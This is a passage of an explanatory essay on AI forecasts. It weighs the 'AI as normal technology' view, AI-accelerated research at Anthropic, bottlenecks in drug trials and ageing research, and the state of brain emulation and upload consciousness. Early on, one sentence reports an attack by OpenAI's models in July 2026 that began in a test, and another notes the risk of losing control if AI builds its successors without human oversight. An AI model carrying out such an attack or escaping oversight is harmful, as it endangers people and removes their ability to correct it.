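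The blogger Scott Alexander argues that evolution never selected humans for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are close to the limit of how accurate forecasts can be. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that this limit depends mainly on the available data. More computing power can find chess moves that no person would, but if the best reading of the polls gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning, it won't turn that into certainty. Their answer works if people already extract nearly all the useful information from the data. If a superintelligence could find a pattern in public records that raised the 60% to 95%, Alexander would be right.

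They also think that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this doesn't seem especially hard. In their view, benefits and risks arise when people use AI, not when companies develop it. That is hard to reconcile with the attack by OpenAI's models in July 2026, which began in a test, before a finished product's safeguards could help.

oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* raises a different problem. If AI will gradually become able to replace humans in much of what they do over the next few decades, "normal" is the wrong word for it, however slowly it happens. Slow change wouldn't prevent gradual disempowerment either, since that process needs no sudden jump in AI's abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist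 of controlling AI, which would keep people necessary. They decline to predict what comes after that, just as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have predicted computers.

### How the progress of 2026 bears on the "normal" view

The evidence that AI speeds up AI research has grown stronger since the essay appeared. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a study of Anthropic. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, a blog post by an OpenAI employee, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) adds that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, "with substantial uncertainty". On that estimate, Anthropic would have reached only about 1.2 times its earlier pace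 without AI.

The study has weaknesses. Anthropic commissioned it shortly before selling shares to the public, and removed from the published version the evidence METR had found most useful. Sceptics also pointed out that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing faster than its models' abilities, and that this spending could explain much of the progress.

Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because it concerns the invention of better AI, not its spread through the economy. They wrote in 2025 that self-improvement wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the AI system. In a footnote, they conceded that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI did achieve it. In his July 2026 talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defends the framework "unless and until" something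 like self-improvement makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones.

Narayanan doesn't think that point has come. He expects AI to take over any work that people can specify precisely, which is the kind METR measured, and people to keep the hard-to-define work between those tasks. He also points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if researchers everywhere relied on similar models and had similar ideas.

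Narayanan welcomes the delay that human involvement causes, because it gives people a chance to check what AI is doing. He thinks people could lose control if AI systems developed their successors in a loop without human involvement. He would rather have governments regulate that loop than limit how much computing power companies may use.

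## How fast superintelligence could cure disease

Regulation slows medicine down, and so does the time it takes to see how human bodies respond to treatment. Amodei's forecast of a century of medical progress in 5 to 10 years assumes that a lack of good ideas is the main limit on biology. Sceptics think the main limit is experiments, and that a superintelligence would have to wait for results from cells, animals and patients just as people do. If they are right, a superintelligence could propose a thousand plausible cures in a week and still need years to find out which ones worked.

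### Why biologists spend so much time waiting

In *Levers for Biological Progress*, Niko McCarty replies to Amodei that many bottlenecks in biology are physical rather than computational. Nearly every experiment in molecular biology requires copying a piece of DNA and putting it into living cells, which takes up to a week. Human cells divide only about once a day. Nobody can reliably predict even whether a plant gene will make a working protein in a bacterium, so scientists have to test it. Deleting the same gene can also affect animals differently. When scientists deleted the gene Akt1 in mice, about 40% died soon after birth and the rest seemed normal.

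Some delays have more mundane causes. McCarty quotes the scientist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was ruining a project. An AI that only read the data could not have detected the leak.

McCarty thinks biology could move faster than this. For example, one salt-marsh bacterium doubles every 9.4 minutes, while the *E. coli* that most laboratories use takes 20 minutes. He also expects AI to speed up research, but thinks scientists first need faster experiments and better measurements, because AI models of the cell will have to learn from the resulting data.

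The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe has long argued that many drugs fail in patients because they are unsafe or do nothing for the disease, and that a better-designed molecule doesn't help if the theory of the disease was wrong. Amodei accepts that experiments are slow and data are poor. He and the sceptics disagree about how much of the delay a very intelligent researcher could avoid.

### A ten-year drug programme

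Suppose a drug programme takes ten years. People spend three of those years choosing a target, designing a molecule, analysing results and writing applications, and the other seven waiting for cells to grow, animals to respond and patients to get better or worse. If AI did the thinking ten times faster, the programme would take 7.3 years. Even if AI did it instantly, the programme would take seven. In general, if waiting takes up a fraction *w* of the time, faster thinking can speed up the programme by at most a factor of 1/*w*, which here is about 1.4.

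That limit applies to a single programme. Medicine as a whole could speed up much more. The table shows this for a group of 15 programmes, one of which produces a drug. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Change | Length of a programme | Programmes | Share that succeed | New drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 15 | 1 in 15 | 1 |
| Unlimited intelligence | 7 years | 15 | 1 in 15 | 1 |
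| Ten times as many programmes | 7 years | 150 | 1 in 15 | 10 |
| Fewer failures | 7 years | 150 | 1 in 3 | 50 |
| Models that predict most results in advance | 2 years | 150 | 1 in 3 | 50 |

Fifty drugs in seven years is about 70 times the original pace, but nobody gets any of them before the seventh year. Amodei could therefore be right about medicine as a whole while the sceptics are right about how long each cure takes. A patient with three years to live would benefit only in the scenario in the last row.

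Running ten times as many programmes in parallel takes roughly ten times as many laboratories and volunteers, and the extra programmes help only if they test different ideas. If 45 programmes each had an independent 1-in-15 chance of success, at least one would succeed about 96% of the time. If all 45 relied on the same mistaken theory of Alzheimer's disease, they would all fail, and researchers would have to learn from the failure and start again. Three such rounds would take 21 years if each programme lasted seven years, or six years if each lasted two.

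### How long trials take and how many drugs fail

Drugs go through three phases of human trials. Phase I mainly tests safety, phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and phase III tests it in a larger group. According to Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, 47% of drugs in phase I succeeded from 2014 to 2023, as did 28% in phase II and 55% in phase III. Regulators eventually approved 92% of the drugs that companies submitted. A drug entering phase I therefore had a 6.7% chance of reaching the market (0.47 × 0.28 × 0.55 × 0.92).

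The success rate of clinical development was 10.4% in 2014, according to pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling*. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* gives rates of 19.1% for blood disorders, 4.7% for cancer and 4.5% for lung disease.

Clinical development took a median of ten years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026). Applied Clinical Trials (2026) gives 9.7 years for 2023 and 8.9 for 2024, so there is no sign yet of lasting improvement. IQVIA attributes the delay to slow enrolment, long trials and gaps between trials.

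Biology causes only part of this delay. Companies could shorten the gaps between trials, and they choose how much to measure. Applied Clinical Trials' *Two Decades of Rising Protocol Complexity* (2026) finds that the median number of outcomes per trial rose from three in 2004 to seven in 2025. Meanwhile, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has come to rely on fewer trials per new drug, with the average falling from 3.4 in 2016 to 1.4 in 2024, according to *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*. Development has still stayed slow, so asking for fewer trials isn't enough to speed it up.

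History gives the sceptics some support, because it shows that better tools don't guarantee more drugs per dollar. The number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, has fallen about 80-fold over six decades, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*. Scientists' tools improved enormously in the same period. The price of reading a human genome, for example, fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021.

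But falling success rates don't prove that biology has become unmanageable. Norstella points out that companies now attempt harder diseases and drop many drugs that face too much competition to make a good return. According to *Challenges and potential of using digital biomarkers in healthcare and clinical trials*, Pfizer raised its phase II success rate from 19% to 53% by using biomarkers, which are measurable signs of what a drug is doing in the body. If the whole industry matched that 53% and nothing else changed, 12.6% of drugs would reach the market instead of 6.7%, but each drug would still spend about ten years in trials.

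### Drugs that work very well

Amodei's main reply is that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need a large study to tell whether it does more good than harm.

A standard rule of thumb supports him. A trial needs roughly 16/*d*² patients in each of two groups, where *d* is the drug's average effect divided by the usual spread between patients. A weak drug with *d* = 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, while a strong one with *d* = 1 needs 16. If a hospital enrols 20 patients a month, it takes 40 months to find all 800 patients for the weak drug and less than two months to find the 32 for the strong one. A strong effect doesn't always shorten the follow-up, though. Doctors who want to know whether a tumour returns within five years must wait five years, unless they can use an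 earlier sign to predict its return.

His example of speed is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which he says took nine months to approve. Moderna gave its first volunteer an injection on 16 March 2020, and the FDA authorised the vaccine for emergency use on 18 December but didn't fully approve it until January 2022. The companies had unusual advantages. Governments paid for production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and the virus spread so fast that a trial of about 30,000 people recorded enough infections to test the vaccine within months.

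Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. But Moderna's large trial didn't start until late July, so two months after the first injection, regulators would have had to rely on blood tests or on trials that deliberately infected volunteers.

He concludes that developing a drug could take about one year from start to finish, and that researchers could fit a few attempts into his 5 to 10 years. Trials now take ten years, so three attempts in a row would take 30. He also hopes that AI will produce better animal and cell models, or even simulations, so that people need fewer attempts. The COVID-19 vaccines make the one-year figure believable for an infection that spreads quickly, but they are much weaker evidence for Alzheimer's disease, which develops over decades.

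### What has happened to AI-designed drugs

Insilico Medicine used AI to find a new drug target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and a molecule called rentosertib that blocks that target. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a phase 2a trial, an early and fairly small test of whether a drug works. At 22 sites in China, 71 patients took either a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, and neither they nor their doctors knew which (BiopharmaTrend, *AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor Shows Lung Function Gains in IPF*, 2025). The amount of air patients could breathe out after a full breath rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres among those on the highest daily dose and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres among those on the placebo.

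AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that side effects were about equally common in all four groups. The result is promising, but each group had only about 18 patients, so a few unusual ones could have shifted an average, and 12 weeks is short for a chronic disease. The data on quality of life were largely inconclusive, and Xu and colleagues call for longer trials with more varied patients around the world.

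AI did save time before the trial. In *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico reports an average of 13 months from the start of a project to a molecule worth testing, compared with an industry average of 2.5 to 4 years. If ten years of trials follow, that saves 11 to 21% of the total time. These are Insilico's own figures and they make the company look good, but even if they are exactly right, they are closer to the second row of the table than to the last.

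Insilico wrote in 2025 that no drug from AI-powered discovery had yet passed all its clinical trials. Takeda has since reported successful phase III trials of zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill. But its discoverers used physics-based simulation as well as machine learning, so people can reasonably disagree about whether AI designed it.

Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of Google DeepMind, has taken longer than it planned to start clinical trials. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had expected AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of 2025, but in January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, according to CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion of new funding on 17 November, it still described its first drugs as moving "towards clinical trials". It didn't name a first candidate or give a date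 for the first human dose, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026).

The company's software has improved, but its schedule has slipped. On the hardest test cases, the software correctly predicts how a small molecule sits in its target about half the time, twice as often as AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's earlier model. The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* notes that nobody has independently replicated the company's benchmark results. The company has raised $7.7 billion, so it is unlikely to be short of money. The delay is consistent with McCarty's view that laboratory work determines the pace of progress, though outsiders can't tell what caused it.

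Some evidence about the wider industry is more encouraging. IQVIA (2026) found that small companies using AI had a 75% success rate in phase I over the latest three years, compared with Norstella's figure of 47% for all drugs. But the two figures cover different companies and years, and the whole industry's rate was also above 75% from 2006 to 2008. Phase I mostly tests safety, so a high rate there doesn't show whether AI is better at finding drugs that work.

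### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme discovery

AI should help most at the start of research, where scientists look for something worth testing. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database. They picked out 3,500 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and narrowed them to 20. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. Anthropic estimated that an experienced scientist would need weeks to months to do this kind of analysis, and Amodei suspected the system could be a new way to edit genes.

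Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, replied that his group had studied the same enzymes for four years, according to the Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He said he found them in 2022 and is named on a 2023 patent filing that includes them. He also said his group had noticed the repeating pattern more than a year earlier, had analysed the same public viral RNA data that Claude later used, and had shared these unpublished findings with Claude while using it for writing and coding. Another scientist, Seth Shipman, confirmed that many people in the field knew about Mestre's systems.

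Mestre worries that Anthropic trained later models on what he had told Claude, but says he can't be sure. Anthropic denies training Claude on users' conversations, and says its biologists had no access to them and it knew of no earlier publication about the system. Both sides could be telling the truth, since two groups searching similar data can find the same thing. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. The exact prompts and the agents' full records would help settle how independent the search was, but Anthropic's report didn't describe the prompts precisely.

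Even by Anthropic's account, the finding brings a treatment little closer. Nobody at the company has worked out what the enzymes do, and no peer-reviewed journal has published the work. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results very interesting but said they didn't demonstrate gene editing. The search took 21 hours, whereas Mestre's group has spent four years on the same enzymes and has yet to publish. This difference fits the sceptics' claim that finding a pattern is the quick part, though a small university group might have been slow for other reasons.

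### Why ageing is a separate problem

Amodei's forecast that people will live to 150 is harder to test than his forecasts about disease. If doctors gave a drug to 60-year-olds in 2027, nobody could confirm until 2117 that it had brought them to 150. A trial could compare death rates sooner, but would still take years. Suppose 10,000 people aged 60 join a trial, each with a 1% chance of dying in the first year. In the untreated half, the risk rises by 10% a year, as de Grey assumes. The other half take a drug that halves the rate of ageing, so their risk rises by 5% a year. After five years, about 300 untreated people and 270 treated people would have died, a difference that could easily be luck. After ten years, the numbers would be about 740 and 595, a difference very unlikely to be luck.

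The same assumptions show how far people are from living to 150.

| What happens to the risk of dying after 60 | Age by which half of people have died |
|---|---|
| It rises by 10% a year, as now | about 82 |
| Medicine halves it at every age, but it still rises by 10% a year | about 88 |
| It rises by 5% a year | about 90 |
| It never rises | about 129 |

Demographers who doubt radical life extension, such as S. Jay Olshansky, rely on calculations like these. Preventing half of all deaths at every age, which would take enormous progress against cancer, heart disease and much else, would add only about six years. Even if ageing stopped at 60, half of people would be dead by 129. For most people to reach 150, doctors would have to make older patients biologically younger or begin treatment decades earlier.

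Amodei expects life expectancy to keep rising as it did in the last century, even though slowing ageing is a different task. He argues that smooth trends in complicated things usually have many unrelated causes, so human science would probably have found some way to continue this one. His argument is a reason to take the possibility of an unexpected advance seriously, but we can't use the trend to predict which treatment would extend life.

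Animal experiments can be faster. A mouse usually lives for two or three years, so researchers can test many drugs in the time a human trial takes. Amodei cites drugs that lengthened rats' lives, which show that a mammal's lifespan isn't fixed, but not that people would gain as much. Laboratory mice often die of cancer, so a drug that mainly delayed tumours could help them far more than it would help people. Results in longer-lived animals have been less clear. In two American studies, researchers fed rhesus monkeys less for decades, and found that the monkeys lived longer in one study but not in the other.

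Amodei guesses that the most important missing tool is a reliable biomarker of ageing, such as a blood test that measures how fast someone is ageing. If changes in people's results over one year predicted how long they would live, researchers could run ten rounds of trials in a decade instead of one. The test would also have to stay accurate once people designed drugs to improve the results. Dyeing grey hair, for instance, hides a sign of age but doesn't make anyone live longer.

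Drug trials would be faster if a blood test could show early whether a drug delays death. A superintelligence could look for such a test in blood samples stored years ago from people who have since died. The samples could show which measurements predicted death, but not whether a new drug that improved those measurements would delay it. Somebody would still have to give the drug to thousands of people and count the deaths, probably for about ten years. The first trustworthy test may therefore take at least as long to establish as the trials it is meant to replace, although researchers could then use it immediately on later drugs.

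### Observations that would settle the dispute

Clinical development time is the easiest thing to track, but its yearly median reacts slowly, because a drug approved in 2027 may have entered trials in 2017. A better measure would be how long drugs that enter trials from 2027 onwards take to reach patients. If many of them took only three or four years, for ordinary diseases as well as emergencies, Amodei would be right that better drugs and rules can remove most of the wait. If AI produced ten times as many candidates but each still took ten years, the sceptics would be right about the speed of individual cures.

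Phase II success rates would show whether AI understands disease or only designs better molecules. About 14 out of 50 ordinary drugs get through phase II. If 28 out of 50 AI-designed drugs did, luck would be an unlikely explanation. If success rates rose only in phase I and stayed near 28% in phase II, that would support Lowe, because the drugs would be safer but still based on wrong theories.

Researchers could test predictive models without waiting for new drugs. An AI company could publish its predictions for 100 phase II trials before anyone knew the results, then compare its accuracy with that of experienced drug developers. If the model was right nearly every time, researchers could justify skipping some experiments. A model that only slightly beat the experts would help companies choose what to test but wouldn't make the tests any faster.

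A randomised trial would be decisive for ageing if a drug first improved a biomarker and the people who took it then died at a lower rate. If biomarkers improved in trial after trial but death rates didn't change, researchers would have learned to improve the biomarkers without slowing ageing.

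## Whether a brain can be copied, and whether the copy would be the same person

Someone who dies before medicine can stop ageing could survive as an upload only if technicians can copy the brain accurately and the copy is the same person. Neuroscientists have made measurable progress on copying brains, but philosophers still disagree about whether the copy would be conscious and whether it would be the person who died.

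### What counts as a brain emulation

When Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap in 2008, the only complete wiring diagram of an adult animal's nervous system was that of a worm with about 300 neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews what has changed since. Emulating a brain requires recording what neurons do in a living brain, mapping how they connect, and turning both kinds of data into a model that can control a body. Researchers have improved all three capabilities. Microscopes could follow a few thousand neurons at once in 2008 and can now follow about a million in a mouse's cortex. Several teams have mapped whole fruit-fly brains.

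The report's online summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, defines a "minimal brain emulation" as one that includes roughly all the neurons, follows an accurate map of the synapses, distinguishes between cell types, treats each neuron as at least a single point that adds up its inputs, and runs on the timescale at which neurons fire. The full report counts a model as "whole brain" if it has 90% of the neurons, while the summary requires 95%. A model of a human brain could meet the 90% threshold and still lack 8.6 billion neurons.

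A model can meet the minimum standard and still be wrong, because faithfulness, meaning how closely its predictions match the real brain, is measured separately. The summary's list also leaves out the changes in connections that let a brain learn. Schons argues in his own essay that any workable emulation needs them. Without them, an upload might keep its childhood memories but be unable to form lasting new ones.

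### What it would cost to map a human brain

The first map of the worm's nervous system, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent maps of small animals cost about $100 per neuron. The table shows these and other figures multiplied by the 86 billion neurons in a human brain.

| Cost per neuron | Source of the figure | Cost for a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| $16,500 | The first worm map | $1.4 quadrillion |
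| $1,000 | Checking alone, for a rodent neuron today | $86 trillion |
| $100 | Recent maps of small animals | $8.6 trillion |
| $1.40 | Schons's projection for a mouse | $120 billion |
| $0.01 | The price at which a human map costs about $1 billion | $860 million |

Most of the money spent on mapping a brain would go to checking the map. Tracing software sometimes cuts one neuron in two or joins two neurons together, and people have to find the mistakes. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200 to $300 million for imaging and $7 to $21 billion for checking, and could take 17 years. That is roughly $100 to $300 for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons. At the same rate, mapping a human brain would cost about $9 to $26 trillion.

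Labor is an obstacle as well as money. According to Schons, a person needs at least 40 hours to check one mouse neuron. Checking the 86 billion neurons in a human brain at that pace would take 1.7 billion people a year of full-time work. Google's PATHFINDER software cuts the work about 80-fold, which still leaves more than 20 million person-years. Mapping a human brain therefore won't be feasible until software can do nearly all the checking.

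Schons thinks this will happen soon, partly because two other techniques make neurons easier to trace. In expansion microscopy, a polymer swells brain tissue to as much as twenty times its normal size, so that ordinary light microscopes can show the synapses. Protein "barcodes" give each neuron its own combination of colours. He sees a path to a full mouse map in about five years for $100 million, which is where the $1.40 comes from, though elsewhere in the essay he puts the cost of the first one in the low hundreds of millions. Scaling up, he estimates about $100 billion for the first human map and tens of billions for each later one. Even if he is right, only governments and a few very rich people could afford uploading at first.

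### Why data is scarcer than computing power

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. It took ten hours to simulate about five minutes of brain activity. The computer was large enough, but the researchers had no map of a human brain's synapses. They guessed the connections from a brain scan of one of the researchers, and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth as many synapses as a real one has.

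The worm is a clearer example. Schons notes that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, more than six times as many as the worm has, yet nobody has built a faithful worm emulation. Researchers lack the numbers that describe each neuron's behaviour. Suppose each incoming signal adds 3 units of charge to a neuron, one signal arrives every millisecond, and a fifth of the charge leaks away between signals. The charge rises from 3 to 5.4 to 7.3, so a neuron that fires at 7 units fires on the third signal. A neuron that needs 16 units never fires, because its charge levels off just below 15. The two neurons could look identical on a wiring diagram.

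Researchers can estimate such numbers by watching neurons at work, but nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about half the neurons in a worm and about 80% of the brain of a zebrafish larva. Most take 1 to 30 pictures a second, too slow to catch every time a neuron fires. In a mouse's brain, light scatters so much that microscopes can't pick out single cells deeper than about 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect complete recordings of mammal brains to stay out of reach for the foreseeable future.

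Like Sandberg and Bostrom, they hope that scientists can learn to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure. Scientists would first record brain activity in small animals and map the same brains, then apply what they had learned to larger brains, which they can map after death but can't fully record. AI might be good at such predictions, but it would need to learn from many brains that had been both recorded and mapped, and hardly any exist. Schons also doubts that AI could speed up every other part of the work, because preparing and imaging brain tissue takes time.

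### What worm, fly and mouse models can do

BAAIWorm, a 2024 model of a worm, simulates 136 neurons in detail and connects them to a virtual body, so the simulated worm's movements change what it senses. It zigzags towards a chemical as a real worm does. The model includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons and reproduces only this behaviour, while real worms also sleep, search for mates and learn which smells mean food.

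Experiments on living worms suggest why having a wiring diagram for nearly 40 years wasn't enough. Researchers used light to activate individual neurons and watched how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often travelled in ways the diagram didn't predict, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm model that includes neuropeptides, an important group of these chemicals. As many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can also vary between worms of the same age and sex, so a diagram of one worm isn't accurate for another.

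Research on the fruit fly better supports the view that structure is enough. A model by Philip Shiu and colleagues connects more than 127,000 neurons according to a map of an adult fly's brain. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. Of the model's 164 predictions about feeding and cleaning the antennae, 91% matched experiments on real flies. The only adjustable number in the model was the overall strength of a synapse, so the researchers could not have tuned it to fit each result separately.

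Both behaviours are reflexes that scientists already understood well, though. The model also can't learn or get hungry, whereas a real fly reacts differently to sugar when it has just eaten. The model's success shows that wiring can determine an inborn response. It is weaker evidence that wiring also determines memories, since two people with the same reflexes can remember different lives.

Nobody has built a comparable model of a whole mouse brain. One of the most detailed models of a region covers about 52,000 neurons in the visual cortex, less than 0.1% of the brain's neurons. The Blue Brain Project modelled 4.2 million neurons of a rat's cortex, but its researchers had no full wiring diagram and placed connections where virtual neurons came close to each other. Their model produced realistic activity, but so could many other combinations of neurons and synapses. Someone who judged an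 upload only by its activity could therefore fail to notice that the copy was wrong.

### The claim of an uploaded fly

In March 2026, the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to clean itself and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon had connected a complete fly brain emulation to a simulated body. Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, according to Carboncopies, a foundation that supports research on brain emulation.

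Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The team combined Shiu's brain model with existing models of the fly's visual system and body. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, but the team used only a handful. Separate programs, trained to imitate walking flies, turned those commands into leg movements. The team chose by hand how strongly a neuron's activity should affect such things as turning, and what the simulated fly saw had little influence on what it did. They write that their results don't prove that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does.

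Kenneth Hayworth, who advises Eon and heads the Brain Preservation Foundation, had warned the company not to claim it had uploaded a fly unless it had very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* The blog post *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asks for such evidence, for example the pattern of activity that a fly's brain uses to track its direction. No independent group is known to have confirmed the claim. Shiu, who worked on the virtual fly, owns shares in Eon and co-wrote the 2025 report, so the report's favourable account of his model isn't fully independent.

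Researchers at the University of Washington showed that a virtual fly can walk without an accurate model of a fly's brain. In *The digital sphinx*, they attached a model of a worm's brain to a virtual fly's body and trained another network to translate between them. The body learned to walk, although worms have no legs. One of the paper's reviewers asked the researchers to repeat the test with scrambled or random connections in place of the worm's brain. If the body still walked, the worm's particular wiring would not have mattered. The experiment means that lifelike movement is poor evidence of an accurate brain model, but it doesn't discredit the feeding and cleaning responses, which Shiu's team had tested against real flies.

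### Whether a preserved brain holds memories

An upload needs an individual's memories, which neither fly model was designed to reproduce. Schons expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people, so it would be a generic human brain. To copy one person, technicians would have to recover her memories from her own brain, most likely after she had died and its activity had stopped.

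Memories seem to survive a halt in the brain's electrical activity. In some heart operations, surgeons cool patients until this activity stops, and the patients wake up with their memories and personalities largely intact, according to *Structural brain preservation*. Worms that had learned a behavior before researchers froze them still showed it after thawing, although *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* notes that nobody has independently replicated the result. These cases are evidence that long-term memory depends on lasting physical structure, but they don't show which structures matter or whether a scanner could read them.

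Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed neuroscientists about how the brain stores memories. They received 312 replies, 230 of them complete. Of the respondents, 33 had published on the subject, and the other 279 came from the lists of a computational neuroscience conference. About 71% agreed that long-term memory depends mainly on how neurons connect and how strong the connections are. Respondents disagreed on how much finer detail a scan would have to capture.

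The survey then asked about brains preserved with chemicals and cold storage, on the assumption that the procedure had worked perfectly.

| Question | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| Does the preserved brain hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories? | 41% |
| Could an emulation reproduce the animal's memory behaviour, using activity recordings only from other members of its species? | 40% |
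| Could it do so if scientists had also recorded the animal's own brain cells? | 62% |

Respondents disagreed sharply. Their answers clustered around 75% and around 10%, so few may have held a view close to the median of 41%. The first two medians are almost equal, which is odd because reproducing an animal's memory behaviour should require far more information than decoding a single memory. Many respondents may think that a scan captures either nearly everything or nothing useful, or they may have given rough guesses to questions they had never considered. The rise to 62% suggests that some of them doubt that structure alone is enough. For a human, getting any missing information would mean recording the brain before death, which nobody can do for more than a tiny part of it.

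Only 12% of the memory researchers and 7% of the conference group replied, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to do so. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for uploading are less likely to have dominated the sample. One author works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which supports research on preserving people after death. The memory researchers gave a lower median than the conference group for decoding memories, 30% against 50%, but so few of them replied that the difference could be chance.

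The median respondent expected the first emulation of a worm around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125, with a 10% chance of a human emulation by 2075. Schons is more hopeful and thinks that if researchers first succeed with a small animal, they could emulate a human brain by the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars, but he says it could take 20 to 50 years longer and cost ten times as much. The higher cost is easier to believe, since he estimates that the first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion. Superintelligence might shorten the wait, but faster research can't recover information that a preserved brain has lost, and the respondents disagreed about whether preserved brains keep the necessary information.

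### Whether the copy would be conscious

Even a perfect copy that remembers her wedding and laughs at the same jokes might have no conscious experience. *Biostasis*, a research roadmap on preserving and reviving people, describes two views. Some researchers think an emulation would be conscious if it carried out the right computation. Others think its parts would have to affect one another physically as the parts of a brain do, which might require a special kind of computer.

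The philosopher David Chalmers defended the first view in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). He starts from a gradual replacement like Moravec's, in which surgeons swap a woman's neurons one at a time for chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did, so she behaves the same at every stage. If she is no longer conscious at the end, her consciousness either vanished all at once when the surgeons replaced a single neuron or faded along the way.

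Chalmers thinks it very unlikely that replacing one neuron out of billions could end her consciousness. If it faded gradually instead, then halfway through she might look at a bright red apple, see only a dull pink, and sincerely insist that it looked bright red. She would be thinking clearly and paying attention, yet be wrong about nearly everything she was experiencing. Chalmers finds this hard to believe too, and concludes that her consciousness would probably stay the same throughout.

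In his second case, surgeons install a chip-based copy of part of her brain beside the original, with a switch between them. If the chips gave her a different experience, flipping the switch could turn the apple from red to blue for her. But she would never notice the change, however often they flipped it, because the two circuits send identical signals.

Critics can accept the conclusions that Chalmers finds absurd. Some patients who go blind after brain damage insist that they can see, so people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Chalmers can reply that damage has disrupted these patients' thinking, whereas the woman with the chips reasons perfectly well. The philosopher John Searle imagined the same operation from the patient's point of view. He thought she might feel herself going blind and try to say so, but hear her own voice calmly describe what was in front of her. But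 she would then have a new thought, "I am going blind", without any change in the signals in her brain. Anyone who believes that thoughts depend on those signals will find this difficult to accept.

Integrated information theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, leads to the opposite conclusion from Chalmers's. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the extent that interactions among its parts make the whole carry information the parts don't carry separately. For example, two lamps might copy each other, so that each is on if the other was on a second ago and off if it wasn't. Someone who sees both lamps can work out the state each was in a second ago, which is two bits of information. Someone who sees only one lamp learns nothing about that lamp's own past, so the information belongs only to the pair. If each lamp copied its own earlier state instead, someone who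 saw both would still learn two bits, but one would come from each lamp and none from their connection. The theory's actual measure, phi, is far more complicated but follows a similar idea.

Phi depends on the physical machine, not the program it runs. In an ordinary computer, each transistor affects only a few others at a time, so Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch argue that such a machine would have almost no consciousness even if it emulated a human brain perfectly. A computer with physical connections like those of a brain might have more. On this view, the woman in Chalmers's example could keep her consciousness if the chips were wired like neurons, but lose it if the surgeons moved her mind to a program in a data centre, which is what most people mean by uploading.

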